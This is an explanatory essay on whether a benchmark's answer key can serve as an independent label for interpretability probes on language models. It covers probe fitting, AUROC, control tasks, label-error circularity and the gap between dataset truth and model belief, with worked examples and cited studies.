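# Can a Behavioural Benchmark's Answer Key Serve as an Independent Target for Interpretability Probes?

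## Probes, answer keys and benchmark scores

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activity to find out what information that activity carries. Researchers first used probes in about 2015 to look for grammatical properties, such as parts of speech, in the vectors that represent words. They now also use them to test whether a large language model's internal state separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

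A probe of this kind needs labelled examples, which a benchmark supplies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. Researchers also use the key to score the model's outputs, and they often compare that score with the probe's. A higher score for the probe looks like evidence that the model encodes answers it does not output. That interpretation depends on the key being an independent target, meaning a label that does not share errors and shortcuts with the evaluation the probe is meant to check.

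### One item and its parts

*BoolQ* (2019) is a benchmark of about 16,000 yes/no questions. Annotators paired each question with a Wikipedia passage that contains enough information to answer it, then marked the answer as yes or no. An invented example is "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?", with a passage that gives both lengths. Its answer in the key is "yes", coded as *y* = 1.

A language model receives the passage and question as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At every layer and token position, it computes an activation, a vector of numbers written here as *h*. From the last layer's activation at the last token, it computes a logit, or raw score, for each token that could come next. A higher logit means a more likely token. To get a yes or no, researchers often ignore everything else the model might write. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) takes the more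 probable of two permitted symbols as the model's answer. If "No" is more probable on the Danube item, the output does not match the key, and the item counts against the model's behavioural score, the share of items on which output and key agree.

### Fitting a linear probe

A linear probe consists of a weight vector *w*, as long as *h*, and a single number *b*. It turns an activation into a probability:

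p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each entry of *h* by the matching entry of *w* and adds up the results. The sigmoid σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, so a sum of 1.2 becomes a probability of 0.77. The vector *w* is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far *h* lies along it.

Fitting means adjusting *w* and *b*, with the language model frozen, so that the probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], averaged over items. For the Danube item, with *y* = 1, a probability of 0.77 gives a cross-entropy of 0.26 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Since *w* can have thousands of entries, most recipes add a penalty on large weights. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) uses a typical recipe,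 which trains the probe on final-token activations for 1,000 steps of a standard optimiser with weight decay of 0.1, using 70% of each dataset for training and 30% for testing.

A probe's results can depend on which token it reads. Many probes read the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. *LUMOS* (2026) instead appends a candidate answer to the question and reads the last token of the combined text, once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tries to detect benchmark questions that leaked into training data, and argues against reading after the answer because the activation by then reflects how the model scores the answer it has just read. A probe there may therefore pick up whether the model would have got the item right.

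Researchers don't know in advance which layer is best, so they fit one probe per layer and keep the one that scores highest. They have to choose it on data other than the test set, since the best of several dozen scores will be partly luck. *LUMOS* chose the layer on a development set and reported the score on a separate test set. *BoolQ* comes already divided into 9,400 training, 3,200 development and 3,200 test questions. Similar items also need care when the data is split. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had models write several programs for each programming problem and then judge them. They split the data 60/20/20 by problem, so all programs for one problem stayed in the same part. Such a held-out test set can reveal that a probe has merely memorised its training items, but not that it has learned a quirk found throughout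 the key, because the same annotators or test suites labelled all the parts.

### Reading the score

Accuracy is the share of test items on which the probe's prediction, usually "yes" when *p* exceeds 0.5, matches the label. It needs to be compared with a baseline. In *BoolQ*'s training set, 62.31% of the answers are "yes", so always answering "yes" would be right on about 62% of similar items.

AUROC, the other common measure, uses no threshold and depends only on ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting one half. Suppose a probe gives two yes-items scores of 0.9 and 0.65 and two no-items scores of 0.7 and 0.6. It ranks three of the four yes/no pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 is only 50%, because all four scores are above the threshold. The always-yes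 rule has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance. As Jayabahu points out, an AUROC well below 0.5 still carries information. Reversing a score with AUROC *a* gives an AUROC of 1 − *a*, so a probe at 0.1 separates the items as well as one at 0.9, but in the opposite order.

AUROC can overstate how well a probe identifies correct answers when a benchmark has several candidate answers per question, because a probe that only recognises easy questions will still rank many correct answers above incorrect ones. Campos and colleagues measured this effect in their predictors of program correctness. When they applied the predictors to a new programming language, the AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81 across all programs, but between 0.58 and 0.64 among programs written for the same problem.

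### Two labels from one key

The key can label an item in two ways. The truth label records whether a statement or candidate answer is correct according to the key. The correctness label records whether this particular model's output matched the key. For a yes/no question, with "yes" as the candidate answer, the four cases are these:

| Key | Model's output | Truth label | Correctness label |
|---|---|---|---|
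| yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| no | no | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows the Danube item, which the model got wrong. Its truth label is 1 for every model. Its correctness label is 0 here, but would be 1 for a model that answered "yes". The two labels match whenever the model answers "yes" and differ whenever it answers "no". If a model answers every item on a benchmark correctly, all the correctness labels are 1, so a probe can't learn anything from them.

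Probes trained on the truth label (whether a program is correct) and the correctness label (whether the model's verdict on the program is correct) can behave quite differently, even at the same token of the same model. Campos and colleagues trained both kinds on Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight coding model, using a suite of software tests as the answer key. On LiveCodeBench, a set of algorithmic puzzles, the truth probe reached an AUROC of 0.844 and the correctness probe reached 0.699. On BigCodeBench, which has more practical tasks, the truth probe still reached 0.656, but the correctness probe fell to 0.480, slightly worse than guessing.

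A probe trained on correctness labels may not detect correctness itself. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting, from the last token of the prompt, whether the program the model is about to write will pass its tests. The model hasn't written the program at that point, so the probe can only be forecasting, perhaps from how hard the task looks. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, which a model need not represent at all. In its experiments, activations improved the prediction of correctness over prompt features by at most about three percentage points, which was within the noise.

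### The logit margin

Some of what a probe might find is visible without one. The logit margin is the difference between the model's own output scores for two candidate answers:

m = logit(Yes) − logit(No)

If the Danube item gives "Yes" a logit of 14.1 and "No" a logit of 14.9, the margin is −0.8. The sign gives the model's answer, and the size shows how close the two options were. If only these two options are considered, the probability of "Yes" is σ(−0.8), or about 0.31. Calculating the margin requires no labels or training.

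The margin also resembles a linear probe. A transformer (the standard architecture of language models) computes each token's logit as the dot product of a fixed vector for that token and the normalised activation of the last layer. The margin is therefore a linear readout of that activation, along the direction from the "No" vector to the "Yes" vector. It differs from a probe in that this direction comes from the model's own training, whereas *w* comes from an answer key.

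*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that depends on the answer key. It defines a "truth margin" as the logit of the reference answer minus the highest logit among the other answers, so a positive margin means only that the model matched the key. On the Danube item the truth margin is again −0.8, but if the key's answer were "no", the same logits would give +0.8.

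### Decodable and used

A property is decodable if a probe can recover it from a model's activations. The model uses the property if changing that information in the activations changes what the model does. High probe accuracy shows only that the property is decodable. For example, a probe may well be able to recover the length of the passage from the activation at the end of the Danube prompt, even if the length doesn't affect the answer.

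In *Probing Classifiers*, the standard survey of the method, Belinkov (2021) attributes the gap between what a probe can decode and what the model uses to the design of the experiment. Researchers train the model, freeze it, and then train a probe on its activations without reference to how the model produces its outputs. He cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), who trained models on data in which a linguistic property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. To show that a model uses information, researchers have to alter or remove that information and observe the output. Jayabahu accordingly describes his result as "a claim about decodability, not about belief or use".

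A probe's failure is also inconclusive, because another type of probe may find information that the first one missed. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 predicted the model's final answer to multiple-choice questions with 31.85% accuracy, barely above chance. An attention probe, which can combine activations from many token positions, reached 87.98%.

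### Control tasks and selectivity

The jump from 32% to 88% raises an older worry that the stronger probe may have performed part of the task itself. An activation preserves much of the text that produced it, and a sufficiently expressive classifier with enough labelled examples can learn almost any task from such an input, including tasks that the model never performs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave the first influential answer. They used part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 grammatical tags to each word from its activation. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. If "river" drew tag 12, then every "river" in the training and test data had tag 12, whatever its role in the sentence. A probe can succeed at this task only by recognising each word and remembering its tag,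 because grammar doesn't help predict random tags.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reached 71.2% on the control task's random tags, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the random tags, a selectivity of 4.5. Its slightly higher accuracy on the real task may therefore come more from its greater capacity than from anything in ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. ELMo's second layer gave lower tagging accuracy than its first (96.6% against 97.2%) but higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), apparently because word identity is harder to read from the second layer.

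Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that the best possible performer on a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters, so the task may look little like language. Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring effort as well as accuracy, using code length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the activations. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) cites a result from Voita and Titov in which accuracies at one layer were close on the real and control tasks, at 97.5% and 91.9%, but the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits.

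Control tasks carry over poorly to benchmarks because they depend on words that recur, and a benchmark question normally appears once. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to apply the idea to properties of whole sentences. *Reasoning Theater* includes a random-label control, on which the attention probe fell to 28.24%, but this is less reassuring than Hewitt and Liang's figures. Random labels give a probe no pattern to carry from training questions to new ones, so even a very powerful probe should score near chance. The control would therefore not detect a probe that had learned to work out the real answers from the text.

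In their review *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to report control baselines, prefer the simplest adequate probe, report results for every layer, not just the best one, repeat the fit over seeds and data splits, and test causal relevance separately. They regard probing as a way to generate hypotheses and list evaluating safety from probe results among its inappropriate uses. For probes that separate two sets of items, Braun adds another control, the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences in the text.

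These rules cover the probe and the activations, but not where the labels come from. Belinkov's notation separates the dataset that measures the model from the dataset that trains and tests the probe. In his example the two have different labels, sentiment for the model and parts of speech for the probe. When the probed property is the benchmark's own answer, the labels are the same. Campos and colleagues report such a case for Qwen3-Coder. Averaged over three programming languages, the model's own probability of "Yes" ranked correct programs above incorrect ones with an AUROC of 0.759, and a probe on its activations did so with 0.878. The same test suites supplied the labels that trained the probe and the labels that graded both, which raises the question of what comparing the two scores tells us about what the model knows.

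## The circularity argument and its premises

A probe's score and a model's own score look like two measurements of what the model knows, one taken from its activations and one from its output. According to the circularity argument, comparing them proves less than it seems to, because both depend on the same answer key. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The behavioural score is the share of items on which the model's output agrees with the key.
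2. Researchers train the probe on labels from the key and grade it on labels from the key.
3. One measurement can check another only if it does not share the other's errors.
4. So the probe does not check the benchmark.

Checking the benchmark here means finding out whether its score fairly measures what the model knows. The argument concludes only that comparing the probe's score with the benchmark's would not expose a faulty key. The key could still be perfectly accurate, and the probe could still have found something real in the activations.

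### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is close to a definition, as long as "the key" includes the procedure that compares outputs with the listed answers. When a model writes free text, a program has to determine whether "true" counts as "yes". If the program wrongly rejects the match, the benchmark marks a correct answer as incorrect, just as it would if the key listed the wrong answer.

Premise 2 describes the usual method for supervised probes, and it holds even with a held-out test set, because those labels also come from the key. The premise is only half true when researchers train the probe on a different dataset and use the benchmark only for testing. Errors in the key can then lower the probe's score, but the probe could not have learned them in training.

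The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Psychologists worked out the case for it in the 1950s, when they had to decide whether personality tests measured anything. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes validation as confirmation by independent measurement procedures. Campbell and Fiske argue that every test combines a trait (the property of interest) with a method, so two tests may agree only because they use the same method. They cite a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association scores for courtesy. With a single method, Campbell and Fiske write, there is "no way of distinguishing trait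 variance from unwanted method variance".

For probes, the trait is the model's knowledge of the answers, and the items and the key belong to the method. The probe and the behavioural score share the items and key, but the probe uses activations while the score is computed from outputs, so they aren't simply the same measurement made twice. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree, on a continuum from reliability (agreement between very similar methods) to validity (agreement between very different methods). They accept that partly dependent methods permit some evaluation of validity.

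Premise 3 is therefore too strict. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a measurement cannot reveal errors it shares with the thing it checks. This claim supports only a weaker conclusion, that a probe cannot reveal an error in the answer key if it has learned to reproduce that error.

### The objection that the key came first

The best objection to the argument is that annotators fixed the answer key before the model ran. The *BoolQ* annotators finished their work by 2019, and nothing a newer model computes can change their answers. If a probe can predict those answers for unseen questions from the model's activations, the activations must carry information about the answers or about something correlated with them.

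This is correct, and it rules out one real kind of circularity. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on labels that did depend on the model. They had the model continue its own partial solutions to mathematics problems many times, and trained the probe to predict how often the continuations succeeded. The probe separated two types of failed solution with an AUROC of 0.91. But the success rates also defined the two types, so they treat the figure as a measure of how well the probe fits its training target. A key that annotators wrote in advance doesn't have this problem unless the benchmark has leaked into the model's training data, in which case the key has influenced the model, though not the reverse.

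However, an answer key can be independent of the model without being independent of the evaluation. The key determines which of the model's outputs and which of the probe's predictions count as correct, so a mistake in it can affect both scores, no matter when the annotators made the mistake. Shared labels are the most direct coupling between a probe and an evaluation. The two can also be coupled by shared items or templates, by choosing a probe or layer for its score on the evaluation, or by labels that anyone could recover from the way the items were made.

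### Shared labels

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no items and the key is wrong on 100 of them. All 100 contain the word "always", which appears in no other item. Their correct answer is "yes", but the annotators habitually marked such questions "no". A model answers all 1,000 items correctly, so its behavioural score is 90%.

Researchers now train a linear probe on other items by the same annotators, who had the same habit there, and test it on these 1,000. Suppose one entry of the activation is +1 when the true answer is "yes" and −1 when it is "no", and another entry is 1 when the question contains "always" and 0 otherwise. If a probe has weights of 1 and −2 on these entries, its sum for an "always" question whose true answer is "yes" is 1 − 2 = −1, so it predicts "no". This probe matches the key on every item. A probe that used only the first entry would score 90%, so training favours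 the probe that reproduces the annotators' habit.

The probe's ten-point lead on the original labels comes from copying the annotators' errors, though it looks like knowledge that the model has but doesn't express. With corrected labels, the model scores 100% and the probe 90%, because the probe is wrong on exactly the 100 items where it learned to copy those errors.

If the 100 errors fall at random instead, no feature of the items predicts them. A probe trained on enough items learns the truth and scores 90%, as the model does, so the gap disappears even though the key is just as inaccurate.

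| Errors in the key | Labels used for scoring | Model | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, all on "always" questions | Key | 90% | 100% |
| 100, all on "always" questions | Corrected | 100% | 90% |
| 100, at random | Key | 90% | 90% |
| 100, at random | Corrected | 100% | 100% |

A little algebra gives the general case. Let ε be the share of items on which the key is wrong. Let *g*₁ be the probe's true accuracy minus the model's true accuracy on the items where the key is right, and *g*₂ the same difference where the key is wrong. With only two possible answers, matching a wrong key means giving a wrong answer, so the sign of the second term changes:

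true gap = (1 − ε)g₁ + εg₂

measured gap = (1 − ε)g₁ − εg₂

In the example with the wording habit, ε = 0.1, *g*₁ = 0 and *g*₂ = −1, so the measured gap is +0.1 and the true gap is −0.1. Patterned errors can therefore reverse a gap. If the errors are random, *g*₁ and *g*₂ are equal apart from sampling noise, and the measured gap is (1 − 2ε) times the true one. Random errors in fewer than half the labels thus shrink a gap without reversing it. With 10% random errors, for example, a true gap of ten points would appear as eight.

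Comparing individual items can reveal more than comparing totals. When the errors are random, the model and the probe depart from the key on the same 100 items, which is a good reason to recheck them. When the errors are systematic, the probe agrees with the key on all 100 and seems to confirm that the model was wrong. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a formal condition that explains the difference. Adding an observer to a group lets the group distinguish more only if the new observer separates some pair of inputs that no existing member separates. In the example, the probe gives a sum of −1 both to a question whose true answer is "no" and to an "always" question whose true answer is "yes". The key also marks both "no", so the probe doesn't help distinguish the mislabelled questions from those correctly marked "no".

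How often real errors follow a pattern is an empirical question. *Hard or Mislabeled? (2026)* gives one reason to expect them to be spread unevenly. Benchmark designers often make a test harder by keeping the items that existing models fail, and in image-recognition benchmarks this raises the share of wrong labels. The worked example is an extreme case in which the annotators mislabelled every item that the model "fails", so a researcher who looked for hidden knowledge among those failures would be looking only at mislabelled items.

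### Label errors in a study of reasoning failures

Subhnil and colleagues found patterned errors in their own data and measured the effect. They had two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight reasoning model, attempt 35,854 hard mathematics problems, which gave 144,000 solutions per model. A grading program marked each final answer, and they trained a probe to predict that mark from the model's activations. Some marks were wrong. The stored labels counted a solution as incorrect if it answered "true" or "false" when the reference answer was "yes" or "no", and did the same to correct answers to some true-or-false questions whose reference answer was a letter. These errors depend on the answer's format, so a probe could in principle learn them, just as the probe in the worked example learned the annotators' habit.

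The study focuses on misses, which are solutions graded incorrect that the probe gives at least a 0.5 probability of being correct. If the grading program wrongly rejected a solution, the "miss" is actually a correct prediction. Removing these errors lowered the miss rate, as expected, but only slightly. For the larger model, the rate fell from 79.7% to 77.9% on problems that appeared to be beyond the model from the start, and from 81.5% to 80.0% on solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable. The probe's AUROC for predicting whether an answer was correct rose by at most 0.004. The main findings held, so a fault in shared labels doesn't always invalidate a comparison.

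The effect was larger for a second classifier, which used features derived from activations to distinguish these two kinds of failure. Subhnil and colleagues had decided in advance that it had to beat the best baseline without activations by 0.05 AUROC. With the stored labels, its lead was 0.049 for the smaller model and 0.055 for the larger one. When they removed problems with suspect labels, the leads grew to 0.065 and 0.083. Both predictors scored lower after the removal, but the baseline fell further. For the larger model, it fell from 0.666 to 0.617, while the classifier fell from 0.721 to 0.700. The wording of a question may have helped to predict the grading errors, which would have raised the baseline's original score. The removed problems may also have included genuinely unsolvable ones that were easy to recognise from their text. The analysis doesn't separate these explanations.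 Either way, the result for the smaller model passed the threshold only after the problems with suspect labels were removed.

### Shared items and templates

A probe can also be coupled to an evaluation because it was trained on the same items or closely related ones. Most problems in the same study had four solutions. Subhnil and colleagues normally kept all solutions to a problem together, in either the training or the validation data. For comparison, they also split the solutions without regard to the problem, and 97.6% of the validation solutions then shared a problem with at least one training solution.

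The leak barely changed the smaller model's headline score, an AUROC of 0.817 with the leaky split and 0.814 with the clean one. It had a much larger effect on a finer result, the difference between the miss rates for two types of failure. After controls, that difference was 0.085 with the leaky split and 0.037 with the clean one. Subhnil and colleagues had agreed to count a difference as an effect only if it was at least 0.08, so the leak alone would have turned a negative result into a positive one.

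Templates can cause a milder version of the same problem. If researchers generate items by inserting names into a fixed sentence, a "new" item may differ from a training item by a single word. Splitting the items at random then tests only whether the probe can handle a new name, not a new question.

### Choosing the probe by its score

When researchers choose a probe for its score on an evaluation, part of that score is due to luck. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models (2025)* looks for a direction in activations that separates test prompts from ordinary use. The researchers trained 480 probes, one for each combination of six training datasets and 80 layers. For each dataset, they kept the probe with the highest AUROC on one set of questions from a benchmark called SAD, then validated the six selected probes further. Their scores on the SAD questions are no longer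 a fair test, so the case for the probes depends on the later data. *The Knowing-Saying Gap (2026)* also picks the layer with the highest average AUROC, then refits the probe there on all the samples for later stages of the study, which leaves none from the same set for testing the refitted probe.

In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call this error double dipping, which means using the same data to select something and then to analyse it. In their demonstration, volunteers in a brain scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to select voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) that responded differently under different conditions, and only then divided the scans into training and test data. A simple classifier could apparently decode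 both the type of object and the volunteer's task with more than 90% accuracy.

The same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers, which contained no information about the task or the type of object. When the researchers selected the voxels from independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object was about 75%. Of 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, 57 contained at least one circular analysis, although Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the papers' main claims were wrong.

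Choosing one layer out of 80 offers fewer ways to fit noise than choosing a subset of the voxels in a brain region, so the inflation in probing studies is probably smaller. It can still matter when a study's claim rests on a small lead. *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information (2026)* tests probes on labels that contain no information beyond the model's outputs. In some comparisons, a probe on the activations still appears to improve the prediction, and the paper examines how much this depends on which checkpoint from the probe's training researchers keep.

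As a remedy, Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend selecting on one set of data and testing on another, because chance patterns don't repeat in new data. This solves the problem of choosing a layer by its score, and using new items also solves the problem of shared items, but neither solves the problem of shared labels. If annotators who always mark "always" questions "no" label a thousand new items, those items are independent data by the usual statistical standard, but their labels reflect the same habit.

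### Labels that follow from how the items were made

New items also fail to help when the process that created them determined their labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call such labels provenance-inherited. If an item *x* was produced under some condition *C*, such as the prompt that generated it or the model that wrote it, its label *y* is provenance-inherited when it is a function of that condition, *y* = *g*(*C*), and does not come from someone who read *x* without knowing *C*. Such labels can be correct on every item, but the condition may also leave traces in the wording or length of the text, and anything that can detect those traces can predict the label without understanding the item.

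Chen and colleagues study labels that researchers use to evaluate language models as judges. Each label marks the better of two responses. In one set, the label followed from the role each response was given when the pair was created. A predictor that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, chose the "better" response in 99.6% of 5,078 pairs. On four public sets of comparisons, the same kind of predictor was right on 55% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest figure came from MT-Bench, whose labels are votes by human readers. The definition suggests that such votes should be harder to predict from surface features, and Chen and colleagues say they cannot explain the result. One possible explanation is that human readers prefer longer answers. Labels that come from independent reading can therefore also be easy to predict from surface features.

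Probing studies often create their labels in this way. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* trains a probe to distinguish clean contexts from ones with a deliberately corrupted value. The labels are correct because the researchers know where they put the errors. But the paper acknowledges that the corrupted values can differ from the originals in their digits, units, magnitude or length, so some surface cues correlate with the label by construction. To test whether the probe relies on such cues, the researchers leave one type of error out of training and check whether the probe can still detect it. If a model uses the same cues to answer such items, both its behavioural score and the probe's score can be high even if the model hasn't recognised an error.

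### Four claims about what a model knows

When two measures of a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering whether neither method is adequate, whether one of them measures something else, and whether the trait is a single thing at all. All three possibilities are open when a probe scores higher than the model it reads. "The model knows the answer" can mean several things, and the couplings do not affect them equally. Four claims need separate tests:

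1. **The information is decodable.** A probe can recover the key's labels from activations on unseen items. Shared items and selection by score can inflate this result. Errors in the key do less damage, as long as the claim is about the key's labels and not about the truth. In the worked example, the annotators' habit is decodable too.
2. **The model holds it true.** The model treats the answer as correct, which is a stronger claim than that its activations contain enough information to work out what the annotators wrote.
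3. **The model knows more than it says.** This claim usually rests on the gap between the probe's score and the model's, and patterned errors in the key can reverse that gap.
4. **The benchmark measures what it is named for.** A high score on a reading benchmark, for instance, reflects an ability to read. If the labels can be predicted from the length of the items, a probe trained on those labels can succeed without any sign of reading in the activations, and its success is no evidence that the benchmark tests reading.

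## Correct answers and what the model holds true

An answer key, even one without errors, lists facts about the world or what its writers believe are facts. A claim about internal knowledge is about what the model holds true, and the model may never have learned a fact in the key or may have learned it wrongly. In either case, a probe that matches the key on that fact does not match what the model holds true.

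"The city of Bissau is in Congo" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" are both false. In this example, the model's training text never mentions Bissau, but the model has learned the common mistake about Sydney and holds it true. The key correctly marks both statements false, so *y* = 0 for each and the cross-entropy for a probe's probability *p* is −log(1 − *p*).

On the Bissau statement, a probe that accurately described the model would output *p* = 0.5, with a loss of 0.69. If the activations contain a cue that correlates with false statements, such as a Portuguese-looking name next to a French-speaking country, the probe can output 0.2 and reduce the loss to 0.22. On the Sydney statement, an accurate output might be 0.9, with a loss of 2.30, while an output of 0.1 has a loss of 0.11. Training therefore favours a probe that contradicts the model, provided something in the activations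 distinguishes the statements on which the model tends to be wrong.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) compares such a probe to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The forecaster reverses everything the uncle predicts and does very well. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't what the uncle believes.

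Accuracy against the key is therefore a poor measure of how well a probe reads a model. Suppose a model holds the right answer on 70 of 100 true-or-false items, a common error on 20, and no view on 10. A probe that read the model perfectly would match the key on the first 70 and, if it had to guess, on about five of the last ten, so it would score about 75%. A probe that scored 90% would look better, but it would contradict what the model holds true on at least ten items.

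### Two label distributions and a third class

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), the source of the Bissau example, argues against treating ground-truth labels as faithful proxies for a model's knowledge. It distinguishes two distributions of labels: *G*_D, which belongs to the dataset and reflects what people know, and *G*_M, which reflects what the model absorbed in training (*K*). Researchers fit the probe to *G*_D and then interpret its output as *G*_M. This is safe only if the two match, which researchers usually can't check because they don't know exactly what the training data contained.

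The two distributions may not have the same classes. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call a statement φ true for the model if P(φ | *K*) reaches a threshold, and false if P(¬φ | *K*) reaches a separate threshold. If neither does, the statement belongs to a third class, "neither". The Bissau statement would be in this class for a model that has learned nothing about Bissau, but a probe with only two outputs has to classify it as true or false.

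Their own method, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), has three classes. It also drops the assumption that the last token carries the relevant information, and works as follows:

1. Treat each statement as a "bag" of activations, one per token, with a single label for the whole bag. Fit a linear classifier that has to find at least one positive token in each positive bag and none in the negative bags.
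2. Score every token in the positive bags. Relabel as positive only the highest-scoring tokens that also lie in the part of the statement that settles its truth, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
3. Fit an ordinary linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.
4. Do this three times, for true against the rest, false against the rest, and neither against the rest, and combine the three scores into probabilities.
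5. Use conformal prediction, a calibration technique, to turn the scores into a set of labels that contains the ground-truth label with at least a chosen probability. A set with two labels signals uncertainty.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the method on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They wrote about 22,700 statements on the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. For the third class, they invented entities so that no model could have learned about them, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate".

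Probes trained only on true and false statements often assigned statements about the invented entities to one of those classes with confidence. They also transferred poorly to new topics, and in some settings did worse than asking the model. sAwMIL transferred best. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites. They scored 1.93 on a measure that has a maximum of 2 and would be close to 1 if they lay on a single axis.

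The researchers also moved activations along each probe's "true" direction and compared the effect on the correct continuation with that on a random one of the same length. The extra effect on the correct continuation, in standard deviations of the unexplained variation, was 0.439 for sAwMIL and 0.155 for a probe that uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. A third probe reached 0.411 even though it classified statements less reliably, so a direction can influence the output without being a good guide to truth.

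These results are good evidence that two classes are too few, but they don't close the gap between *G*_D and *G*_M, because the labels "true" and "false" still come from reference databases. The Bissau statement would train the "false" class even if Bissau had never appeared in the model's training data. The conformal guarantee also concerns the dataset's label, so it doesn't establish how often the method recovers the model's own verdict. With the invented names, a probe might be detecting odd strings of letters rather than a lack of knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that these stand-ins need further validation.

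### Criteria for belief and representation

Philosophers have proposed conditions for attributing a representation to a model that go beyond agreement with an answer key. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for belief in particular: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They regard each as a matter of degree.

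A key-trained probe that does well on unseen items satisfies Harding's information condition. Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy condition is similar but depends on the choice of items, because it applies only where researchers know the answer and are confident that the model has true beliefs. They compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where an interpreter starts with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, and leaves monetary policy for later. A benchmark designed to be difficult is the wrong place to start, because nobody can be confident about what a model believes on items it keeps failing.

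Coherence requires, among other things, that a statement and its negation receive opposite verdicts. Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on LLaMA 30B, an open-weight model, using sets of statements that contained few negations. Probes on the last layer, trained on other topics, were right on 82.6% of a set of scientific facts but only 40.8% of negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". High accuracy on the original statements therefore did not ensure high accuracy on their negations. Adding the original scientific facts and 550 labelled negations about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated versions to only 52.6%.

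Coherence can also replace the key altogether. Contrast-Consistent Search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a probe on pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, without truth labels. For each pair, it minimises

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested this on LLaMA 30B, the probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. At the last layer, one probe had learned to detect the word "not": it assigned an average probability of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to negated ones, although about half of each kind were true. Training a probe without the answer key therefore avoids the annotators' errors, but it doesn't ensure that the probe finds what the model believes.

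Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects. A probe trained and tested on one benchmark can't show this, and the poor transfer of the two-class probes in the sAwMIL study is evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein treat the condition as partly practical. A model might track truth differently in every domain, but then researchers couldn't read its beliefs on a new topic.

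As a test of use, they imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain. If researchers push the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and it then recommends a newspaper, the model was using that belief. Fitting a probe to an answer key can't provide this kind of evidence. The equivalent test for the uncle is which shares he buys with his own money.

Misrepresentation causes the most trouble for a probe trained on the answer key. To find a case, researchers need an item on which the model's internal state marks a false statement as true, as with Sydney. But a probe that reads this state correctly counts as wrong on that item, in both training and testing. If the probe still reads the state correctly after training, researchers cannot tell this from an ordinary probe error by the score.

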